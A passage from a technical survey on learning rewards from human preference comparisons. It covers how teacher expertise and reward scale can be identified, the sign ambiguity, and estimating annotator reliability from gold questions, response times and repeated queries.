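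Features of the behaviours can connect teachers in much the same way. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of behaviour x and w lists their weights. The derivation has four steps:

1. The reward gap for a pair is w·d, where d is the difference between the two items' features.
2. Teacher k's log-odds on that pair are therefore β_k(w·d), which is the same as (β_k·w)·d.
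3. As Liu and colleagues point out, fitting a reward of this form is a logistic regression on feature differences. A separate regression for teacher k recovers the vector β_k·w.
4. The vectors of any two teachers are multiples of the same w, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their β values.

If the features are a robot's speed and smoothness, and the regressions give coefficients of (2, 4) for one teacher and (1, 2) for another, then the first teacher is twice as reliable, even if the two never judged the same clips. The choices do not determine the scale of the weights or the β values, because weights of (1, 2) with β values of 2 and 1 fit exactly as well as weights of (2, 4) with β values of 1 and 0.5.

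If the second teacher's vector is (4, 2) instead, multiplying it by a single number cannot give the first teacher's (2, 4). The first teacher weights smoothness twice as much as speed, and the second does the opposite. The assumption that the teachers share a reward and each have a constant β therefore fails. The teachers may have different tastes, but a missing feature or a β that changes with the query could also make the vectors point in different directions. Estimated vectors never line up exactly, so the difference should be checked against the sampling error.

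The pairs also have to cover the features well enough. If the first teacher sees only clips that differ in speed and the second sees only clips that differ in smoothness, the regressions give β₁·w₁ and β₂·w₂, which share no weight that could cancel.

Language models make the argument harder to apply. Liu and colleagues list feature vectors with 768 entries for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for Mistral 7B, so a separate regression for each teacher would take thousands of comparisons per person. Fitting one shared w and a single β for each teacher needs far fewer. Training usually adjusts the features along with the weights, which is a more serious difficulty. A network flexible enough to fit each teacher's pairs independently of the others can do so without keeping the rewards on one scale.

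### An identifiability theorem

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a general result that doesn't assume any particular form for the reward. Each teacher has one constant β, which may be negative. The theorem has two conditions, both about which comparisons exist:

- Draw a point for every behaviour, and join two points if at least one teacher with a nonzero β has compared them. It must be possible to get from any point to any other along these lines.
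- Draw a second graph with a point for every teacher whose β isn't zero. Join two teachers if both have compared the same pair and its two items differ in reward. This graph must also be connected.

Now suppose that two sets of rewards and β values, (r, β) and (r′, β′), predict the same probability for every observed comparison. The theorem states that there are constants a and b, with a not zero, such that

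r′ = a·r + b for every behaviour, and β′_k = β_k / a for every teacher.

The proof runs as follows:

1. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal products: β_k·Δr = β′_k·Δr′ for every pair that teacher k compared.
2. On all of teacher k's pairs, then, Δr′ equals Δr multiplied by a number a_k = β_k/β′_k that doesn't depend on the pair.
3. Two teachers with a pair in common have the same Δr and the same Δr′ on it, so they must have the same a_k. Since the graph of teachers is connected, all teachers share one number a.
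4. Adding up the gaps along a path from one fixed behaviour to any other gives r′ = a·r + b.

In the example where the expert sees only A and C and the novice sees only B and C, the graph of behaviours is connected but the graph of teachers isn't. The second condition, a connected graph of teachers, is sufficient but not necessary, because in the closed loop the ratio could be recovered from teachers who had no pair in common.

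The theorem assumes exact choice probabilities, whereas most real pairs get only one answer. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't apply to the paper's robot simulations, in which every teacher labels a private set of pairs. They describe the shared reward network, the only connection between different teachers' labels in these simulations, as an optimisation mechanism and not an identifiability result.

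### The sign ambiguity

Dividing every β by the largest one in absolute value fixes the scale in the theorem, but a can still be either 1 or −1. Three teachers with β values of 1, 1 and −1 make the same choices under the reward r as teachers with −1, −1 and 1 under −r. This sign ambiguity is much worse than an unknown scale, because an agent trained on −r looks for the worst behaviour.

Hosseini and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that reliable teachers outnumber reversed ones, but the teachers' choices can't confirm that assumption. If most of the teachers share a misconception, such as a belief that longer answers are better researched, the majority will support the wrong sign on the queries that the misconception affects.

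When teachers specialise, the ambiguity can affect just one domain. If a teacher's β can differ between two domains and no informative comparison connects them, the learned reward can be right in one and reversed in the other. In the earlier example of teachers who specialised in slow or fast robot movement, β was 0.92 for two slow clips and about 0.018 for a slow clip paired with a fast one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the number of answers needed to tell which item is better grows as 1/(β²·Δr²), so for the same reward gap Δr, the mixed pair would take roughly 2,500 times as many answers as the slow pair.

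### When expertise depends on the query

In the theorem, each teacher has a single β. The β-function of Daniels-Koch and Freedman assigns each teacher a value for every pair, which is more realistic but leaves far more values to determine.

Suppose first that β can take any positive value on any pair. Choose any other reward r′ that ranks the items in the same order as the true one, with the same ties. On each pair with different rewards, set

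β′ = (observed log-odds) / Δr′

The numerator and denominator have the same sign, so β′ is positive. The product β′·Δr′ equals the observed log-odds, so every choice rate fits perfectly. If β can also be negative, r′ doesn't even have to keep the order.

The table shows three explanations of the same answers. The true rewards of A, B and C are again 1, 2 and 0, and the teacher's true β is 1 on every pair.

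| Pair | Log-odds | β if rewards are 1, 2, 0 | β if rewards are 1, 100, 0 | β if rewards are 2, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B over A | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | −1 |

Rewards of 1, 100 and 0 for A, B and C put the outcomes in the correct order, but order alone isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can choose between getting A for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of B and a 90% chance of C. Under the true rewards, the gamble is worth 0.2 and A is worth 1, so A is the better choice. Under the alternative rewards, the gamble is worth 10 and A is still worth 1, so the agent takes the gamble.

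The rewards in the last column rank A above B. They fit because β is negative for that pair, which implies that the teacher is an expert on B and C but ranks A and B backwards. Any rewards can be made to fit this way unless they give two items the same reward when the teacher's choices between them aren't evenly split.

Adding more teachers doesn't help, because each one has a new β-function. With three items, each teacher provides three choice rates but also adds three unknown values of β, so no data is left for estimating the rewards.

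Xing studies a related model in which β, which can't be negative, depends on how much attention the query gets. A separate term covers default tendencies, such as a habit of picking the first item. A choice rate near 50% may then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that takes effort to notice, like a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing proves that no method can separate reward, attention and defaults using choice probabilities alone. On this account, a developer who gives less weight to queries with split answers may be discounting some of the most important differences.

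Choices can at least reveal that β isn't constant. If β is constant and there are no default tendencies, the log-odds around any closed loop add up to zero, because the reward gaps do. Following the pattern of an example from Xing, suppose β for the same three items is 0.1 for B against A, 0.05 for B against C and 0.5 for A against C. The log-odds are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so the teacher prefers the better item in every pair. But the log-odds for B over A, A over C and C over B add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no single reward function with a constant β can match all three. A standard reward model fitted to equal numbers of answers on each pair wrongly ranks A above B, since A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 52.5%.

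Xing applied this test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers, and found more of this inconsistency than sampling noise would produce. Voters with different tastes could also produce it, so the finding counts against a single reward with a constant β but doesn't show that attention is the cause. Passing the test wouldn't prove the reward is right either. If teachers like a familiar format, each item in that format gets a fixed bonus, so the log-odds still sum to zero and the reward model learns the bonus as part of the reward.

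### Constraints that help

Estimating query-dependent expertise therefore requires restricting how β can vary or using information beyond the choices. One possible restriction is to give each teacher a single β per domain. If a teacher's regression vector is (2, 4) for slow clips and (0.5, 1) for fast ones, the teacher's β is four times as large for the slow clips, provided that the same feature weights apply to both. The Gaussian β-function is also a restriction, since it describes a teacher with a few numbers. In either case, a specialist whose expertise does not fit the restriction will distort the learned reward.

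Another option is to collect some absolute judgments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and a spread. A larger spread makes choices noisier, whereas a larger β makes them less noisy. The paper shows that comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the rewards or the joint scale of reward and spread, and proves that judgments against two fixed thresholds determine both the average reward and the spread. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgments put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its average reward is 1 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. The method requires people to agree on where the thresholds are. Gold questions are another kind of anchor, because their known answers can determine the sign.

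### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that having the algorithm prefer the simplest explanation that fits cannot replace restrictions chosen by hand. They consider all behaviour, not only comparisons, and explain it by a reward together with a *planner*, whatever procedure turns the person's reward into actions. A teacher's planner would include expertise, attention and beliefs about the agent.

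For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A trivial one ignores the reward and always acts in the observed way. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore doesn't narrow down the reward at all.

To test whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

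- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person's only desire is to do exactly what he or she does, and the planner is perfect.
- The person wants to avoid everything he or she does, and the planner always picks the worst action.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation must also describe human biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price that someone will pay for chocolate. Every explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner, predicts the same behaviour, and has a program of almost the same length. The sign ambiguity therefore applies to behaviour of any kind.

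The argument has two weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages in which a few basic operations are short. The claim that sensible explanations are complicated is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. But the result about the twin doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity can't determine the sign.

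The theorem does not apply to the Bradley–Terry model with a positive β because that model severely restricts the planner. It assumes that people choose better items more often, by an amount that depends on how much better those items are. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative, since they define what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

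### What added assumptions achieve

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer what people value while assuming little about how they plan. In their experiments, simulated people demonstrated routes through a grid, and the algorithm had to infer which squares they valued. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. The algorithm represented the planner as a neural network. This relied on the assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids.

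That assumption alone leaves the sign open, so they added one of two others. In one version, the algorithm knew the true rewards for some of the grids and learned the planner from those first. In the other, it knew no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so training started from a planner that imitated an optimal agent. They scored each method by how much true reward an agent would get by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over twelve kinds of demonstrator:

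| Method | Share of maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, without that start | 2.6% |

The version without the near-optimal start predicted behaviour better, even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. A model of expertise can likewise predict teachers' choices well while its reward is wrong, so predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether the model has correctly separated expertise from reward.

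Shah and colleagues found that an exact planner reached 98% of the maximum for the optimal demonstrator, against 87% for the neural planner trained with known rewards. They concluded that the harm from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their full results favor learning more than this suggests, because the exact planner did badly with several of the noisy demonstrators and averaged only 72% over all twelve. All of the demonstrators were simulated, and demonstrations show more of a person's reasoning than a choice between two clips does.

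### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Every assumption about teachers will be wrong to some degree, so it matters how errors in the teacher model affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about rewards inferred from demonstrations.

The discouraging result concerns people who choose from a continuous range of actions. However small an error we allow in the model of the person, the inferred reward can be badly wrong for some possible person within that margin. The squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely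 in practice.

The encouraging result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × (average error in the model of the person)

where the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to the reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems. But in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with simulated biases and with one bias derived from real people's play, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward.

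For comparisons, c depends heavily on expertise. In a logistic model with one unknown reward weight, c is at most β²d²/4, where d is the difference in the feature. The multiplier 2/c is therefore at least 8/(β²d²), and halving β quadruples this minimum. Small mistakes about how people choose therefore cause the largest errors when the labels come from weak teachers. For a teacher with β = 0.1, a choice rate of 51% implies a reward gap of 0.4 and a rate of 50.5% implies a gap of 0.2, so an error of half a percentage point halves the inferred gap. For a teacher with β = 3, a change from 95% to 94.5% lowers the inferred gap by about 3%.

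The kind of mistake a person makes also matters. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a person with a systematic bias as noisy harms the inferred reward far more than the bias itself does. A bias can even improve the inference if the algorithm models it correctly. In one example, a person stands near a hole with a reward in either direction. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one it is.

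A perfect teacher always prefers A to C and B to C, so the choice rates are 100% for both pairs and don't show whether A or B has the larger lead over C. A teacher with β = 1 makes mistakes, but makes fewer when the gap is larger. This teacher chooses B over C 88% of the time and A over C 73% of the time, which shows that B's lead is twice A's, provided β is the same for both pairs.

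## Asking, testing and timing teachers

A developer who can't infer a teacher's expertise from their choices might try to measure it another way. The main options are to look at the teacher's qualifications, ask how sure they are, test them, compare their answers with the researchers' own, or time how long they take to answer.

### Credentials

A teacher's qualifications are known before the teacher answers anything, but they may not predict good judgment. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested this on a labelling task with known answers. The 73 participants, all women aged 20 to 27, each read 48 Reddit comments containing a form of "they" and decided whether it meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. Among those recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, the 41 who claimed expertise in English language scored 68.5% and the 25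 who didn't scored 69.0%. Seven local students with strong results in linguistics classes scored 80.8%, but with so few of them, the difference from the Prolific workers wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104).

Hartmann suspects that Prolific's "English language" category was too vague to pick out people trained in linguistics. A verified degree might predict more. Being a native speaker didn't obviously help either, since the Prolific workers were native speakers and the students weren't.

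Established experts label differently from crowdworkers on some subjects. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups' ratings of how people respond to someone else's troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert found the response dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. The chance that at least one crowdworker disagrees rises with the number asked, so the 48% is not an error rate.

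Credentials are also a coarse measure of expertise. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts judging long answers on their exact topic with experts judging answers near it. For each setting, the researchers took the ten questions on which the experts and a language model disagreed most and showed the experts the model's reasoning where it was available. Both kinds of expert kept their own judgment about equally often, but those working outside their exact topic were more willing to adopt the model's answer. Twenty questions are too few to establish much, but the pattern is what we would expect if expertise covers a narrower area than a job title does.

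### Self-reported confidence

Unlike a credential, a teacher's confidence can vary from one query to the next, so it could in principle follow the teacher's β-function. The simplest way to measure it is to add an "unsure" button. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) did this with 480 Prolific workers, who each labelled about 70 images. The paper cites earlier findings that people show little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they give numerical ranges. That supports asking for a choice and an "unsure" option instead of a percentage.

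Even if a teacher isn't overconfident, their confidence reports may not distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones. Suppose two teachers are each right 75% of the time. One reports 75% confidence on every query. The other reports 95% on half the queries and 55% on the rest, and is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second teacher's reports show which answers are more likely to be right.

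Even ideal confidence reports wouldn't separate a teacher's expertise, β, from the reward gap, |Δr|. A teacher with complete self-knowledge would report the probability of having picked the better item, which in the choice model is σ(β·|Δr|). The report saves the developer from repeating the query many times to estimate that probability, but the developer still learns only the product of β and |Δr|. A teacher who has misread the instructions can also be confident in wrong answers.

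### Gold questions

A gold question has a known answer, and developers usually hide it among ordinary queries. The teacher's score is a direct measure of accuracy on questions of that kind, but a short test measures it poorly. If a teacher gets 20 out of 25 right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08

or 8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. If every question had a reward gap of 1, that would put β anywhere between 0.4 and 2.3. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. To separate a teacher who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time by two standard errors, each would have to answer about 126.

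*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives a rule of thumb from earlier work that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A worker who provides 400 labels would get 20 gold questions, and if the worker is 80% accurate, the standard error of the accuracy estimate would be about 9 percentage points.

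These figures assume that a teacher is equally accurate in every domain. If expertise differs between five domains, 25 questions allow five per domain, and the standard error in each is 18 points. With ten domains, a standard error of 8 points in each takes 250 questions per teacher. Pairs that mix two domains need separate tests. Ten domains form 55 combinations, including pairs within one domain, so 25 questions on each makes 1,375 per teacher.

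The best evidence for gold questions in preference data comes from Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They paid 90 Prolific workers to choose the safer of two responses in nine queries, two of them gold, with a bonus for getting both right. Half the workers saw ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select, as in a standard attention check. The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven queries:

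| Type of test | Passed both | Failed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Attention checks with instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

In both versions, workers who passed the test did better work. The researchers conclude that gold questions separate workers better when they resemble the rest of the task. This is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only about 4 points. With 315 scored answers in each version, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points, even treating all answers as independent. The test also had only two gold questions, far fewer than the few tens to a hundred that the paper recommends.

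Its method for finding gold questions is to run a trained reward model over unlabelled queries, keep those where the model is most confident about the winner, and perhaps have human experts filter the result. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of queries where it was most confident. But a reward model trained on pooled labels will also tend to be confident about mistakes its teachers share. If most of them mistook length for quality, some of the gold answers would give teachers credit for making the same mistake.

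Gold questions need clear answers, so they are mostly easy, and easy questions detect carelessness much better than a lack of expertise. At a gap of 3, a teacher with β = 1 is right 95% of the time and has a 30% chance of a perfect score on 25 questions. An expert with β = 3 almost always gets a perfect score, so the two often get the same score. The careless worker described earlier is right only 80% of the time however easy the questions are, so the test does detect that worker.

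Harder questions would help, but someone has to know the answers, and many preference queries have no known answer or no single correct one. Liu, Cai and colleagues give two competent summaries of the history of the bed as an example of a pair unsuitable for testing.

Teachers may also learn to recognise test questions. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can collectively identify gold questions when a large batch contains only a few, and then answer those more carefully than the rest. Another disadvantage of a small pool of gold questions is that the same ones keep coming back.

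Teachers can game even a test they don't recognise if there is a bonus for passing. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and a teacher could reach 90% with full effort. On a 25-question test, easing off to 80% accuracy is risky, because 80% is only 1.25 standard errors above the mark. On a 100-question test it is 2.5 standard errors above, so the teacher can ease off with little risk of failing. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this reduction in effort makes long tests much less valuable than ordinary statistics suggests. With *n* questions and a pass-or-fail bonus set to draw out the desired effort, the variance of the result falls only as 1/√(n·log n), whereas it would fall exponentially if effort were fixed.

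### Agreement with the researchers

Researchers can use their own labels as the answer key for testing teachers, so they don't need to find questions with certain answers. In 2022, as Coyne recounts, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI filtered their labellers by agreement with the researchers, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and banned only a few whose data was very poor.

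The researchers make mistakes too, which lowers the score of a good teacher. If a teacher is right with probability *t* and a researcher with probability *s*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

t·s + (1 − t)(1 − s)

If their errors are independent, a teacher who is right 90% of the time and a researcher who is right 85% of the time will agree on 78% of queries. Anyone who knew the researcher's accuracy could then calculate the teacher's from how often they agree. But the errors are rarely independent, and if the teacher and researcher share a misconception, their agreement overstates the teacher's accuracy.

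Legitimate differences of opinion are a bigger problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) models an attentive annotator's label as a random draw from the opinions of a population. If the population splits 60–40 on a pair, an attentive annotator will agree with an attentive expert 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 2,500 such queries. When the split is 90–10, agreement between attentive people rises to 82%, so comparing annotators with an expert works well only where almost everyone gives the same answer.

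Researchers can still show that a crowd is a poor standard by reviewing its ratings themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, collected about five ratings for each of 900 responses from 468 Prolific workers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while a language model's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. The researchers inspected cases where the model and the workers disagreed and tended to side with the model. They suggest that workers lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time. The researchers also designed the benchmark, so their judgment isn't an independent check.

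### Response time

Response times take almost no effort to collect, and people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that cognitive experiments have documented this pattern. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to choose one item. The total moves quickly towards the better item when the reward gap is large, but fluctuates more and takes longer to settle the choice when the gap is small.

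*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) formalizes this for reward learning. The running total starts at 0 and drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random noise added. The person chooses one item when the total reaches ½ and the other when it reaches −½. This produces exactly the Bradley–Terry choice rates for β = 1. If the choices are scored as ½ and −½, the reward gap equals the average score divided by the average decision time. For example, a gap of 2 gives an average score of 0.38 and an average time of 0.19 in the model's units, and their ratio is 2.

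But this version assumes that everyone is equally skilled and equally cautious. Let the drift be k·Δr instead, where k is the teacher's skill, and let the teacher stop when the total reaches h or −h, where a larger h means more caution. Then

P(better item chosen) = σ(2hk·Δr)

average time = h · tanh(hk·Δr) / (k·Δr)

so β is 2hk, the product of skill and caution (times two). The table shows four teachers who are all right 88% of the time, with their average times relative to the first.

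| Teacher and query | Δr | Skill k | Caution h | Relative time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average teacher, easy query | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Skilled teacher, hard query | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Skilled but hasty teacher, easy query | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weak but careful teacher, easy query | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

The simple formula gives a gap of 8 for the hasty teacher and 0.5 for the careful one, though the true gap is 2 for both. Adding h to the model fixes part of this, because accuracy and time together determine how cautious a teacher is. They still don't separate skill from the size of the gap, so the first two rows look identical. As h approaches zero, the teacher answers instantly and guesses, so the fastest answers may come from people who didn't read the query.

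Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response times without assuming any formula that links them to reward gaps. The method has three steps:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups in which times should be comparable, for instance one group per annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest, and put an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end.
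3. Train the reward model so that its predicted gaps, each measured as the chosen item's reward minus the other's, tend to reproduce this ranking.

The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next entry with probability proportional to e raised to its predicted gap. Suppose the model predicts gaps of 2 and 1 for two comparisons. The ranking has probability 0.49 if the first was faster and 0.22 if the second was faster, so training pushes the model to predict larger gaps for faster choices. With one comparison in a group, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

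Only the order within a group matters, so a habitually slow annotator doesn't distort anyone else's gaps. ResponseRank doesn't estimate expertise, because it removes differences in speed between teachers. It could provide a separate estimate of the reward gaps, which could then be used to measure each teacher's β.

In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the standard reward model with 61% to 83% of the data. Performance dropped when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times at random, so the times contained useful information. A rival method that assumed a fixed formula for response times did worse than a model that ignored them.

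The result didn't carry over to real people. The version of ResponseRank that used response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers with four annotations for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were too long to be informative because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, but they haven't tested this explanation.

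They also tried other signals in place of time. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 points over the standard method. Ranking them by whether the annotator called the preference "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.414). This is the most direct evidence here on self-reported preference strength, and it isn't encouraging. Agreement between annotators worked best, but it requires several answers per pair, and it too depends on the annotators' skill as well as the gap between the two options.

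### Training the teacher

A developer could try to change how teachers choose, instead of measuring how far they depart from the assumed choice model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple driving game. Players lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Everyone learned these rules first, so the researchers knew the reward behind the choices.

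In the standard model, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In another model, they prefer the clip with less *regret*, which is how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the goal that collect two coins, and another shows three moves towards the goal that collect none. The first has the higher total, −1 against −3, but its detour adds six moves to the whole route, so the second has less regret. A teacher who prefers the second clip has made a sensible judgment, but an algorithm that uses the standard model would count it as an error and might lower its estimate of the teacher's β.

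The researchers tried to steer people towards each model by showing them the relevant number for each clip, teaching them to calculate it, or rewording the question. They changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the total reward model and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret model.

| Intervention | Target | People (steered / control) | Did choices fit the target better? | Learned reward |
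| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display the number | Total | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, same game | Total | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Total | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
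| Rewording | Total | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Showing teachers the numbers only demonstrates what is possible, because a developer who had them wouldn't need teachers. Training teachers is more practical, but training them to use regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think calculating regret and then learning the new game's rules tired people out. In a version of the driving game with random teleportation, none of the rewordings significantly moved choices towards its intended model, and one moved them towards a different model.

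The last column is the researchers' reading of how often the learned reward produced near-optimal driving. It doesn't always match the column before it. Training people to judge by totals made their choices fit that model better but made the learned reward worse, so a good fit to the assumed model doesn't guarantee a good reward. Most groups had nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have shifted the results.

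Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest replacing their simulated specialists with real people, either by training different teachers for different tasks or by withholding some of the task information from each. The experimenter would then know roughly who was expert in what, and could use this to check a method for estimating expertise.

### Fixing the sign and the scale

External checks are too weak to measure every teacher in every domain, but a few of them can provide information that the teachers' choices don't. The sign of β is the easiest to determine. Suppose a teacher's β could be either 3 or −3, given the choices. On a gold question with a gap of 1, the teacher will be right 95% of the time if β is 3 and 5% of the time if it is −3. A single right answer therefore favours a β of 3 by 19 to 1, and two right answers favour it by 361 to 1. If each teacher's β is constant and the teachers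 are connected through shared pairs, one teacher's sign is enough to determine all the others.

To fix the reward scale, the developer needs a query whose reward gap is known or agreed. Gold questions with a known winner aren't enough, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves all the winners unchanged. Suppose the developer sets one gap to 1, and a teacher picks the better item in 88 of 100 independent answers to queries with that gap. The teacher's β is then about 2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.6. The other teachers' β values and the remaining reward gaps follow from the ratios that the choices already determine.

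If teachers specialise and no informative comparison connects their domains, each domain needs its own check. With ten domains, asking one consistent teacher in each domain five gold questions would take 50 answers. Testing 40 teachers separately, with 25 questions in every domain, would take 10,000 answers.

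## Estimating expertise from repeated and similar queries

The first of Daniels-Koch and Freedman's two proposals is to measure how much a teacher's answers vary when the query stays nearly the same. Unlike gold questions, this doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers in advance. The simplest version is to give a teacher the same query twice.

### Exact repeats

If a teacher is right with probability p each time she sees a query, whatever she answered before, her self-agreement is again

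a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ ± ½·√(2a − 1)

A self-agreement of 82% therefore means that p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 52% means that p is 0.6 or 0.4. If we assume that the teacher is right more than half the time, we can work out her accuracy without knowing any of the right answers.

For strong teachers, estimating accuracy from repeated queries is about as precise as testing them on gold questions, whose answers are known. If a teacher is right 90% of the time, 20 repeated queries give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 20 gold questions. Repeated queries are far less precise for weak teachers, because self-agreement barely changes with accuracy when accuracy is near 50%. Separating a teacher who is right 60% of the time from a guesser by two standard errors takes about 100 gold questions but about 2,500 repeated queries.

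Repeating queries, even without limit, cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from expertise. A teacher who always picks the longer response will agree with their own earlier answers every time. So will one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* therefore recommends interviews and comparisons between groups to find differences of interpretation.

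Self-agreement also depends on how close the two options are, so an expert judging near ties can look just like a novice judging easy pairs. Giving both teachers the same repeated queries removes this problem, because the ratio of their log-odds then equals the ratio of their β values.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every query. The specialist described earlier, who has β = 3 on half the queries and guesses on the rest, agrees with herself 70% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 82%, but her true accuracy is 73%. A developer who suspects that teachers specialise should therefore compute self-agreement separately for each domain.

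In practice, people remember their earlier answers. Suppose a teacher who is right 60% of the time recalls half of her earlier answers and repeats them. Her self-agreement rises from 52% to 76%, and the formula overestimates her accuracy as 86%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests putting at least 20 other items between a query and its repeat, using different sessions where possible, and repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person. In its example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Long delays also have a drawback. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) notes that people's decisions can change as they tire, so agreement on a repeat at the end of a long day reflects fatigue as well as skill.

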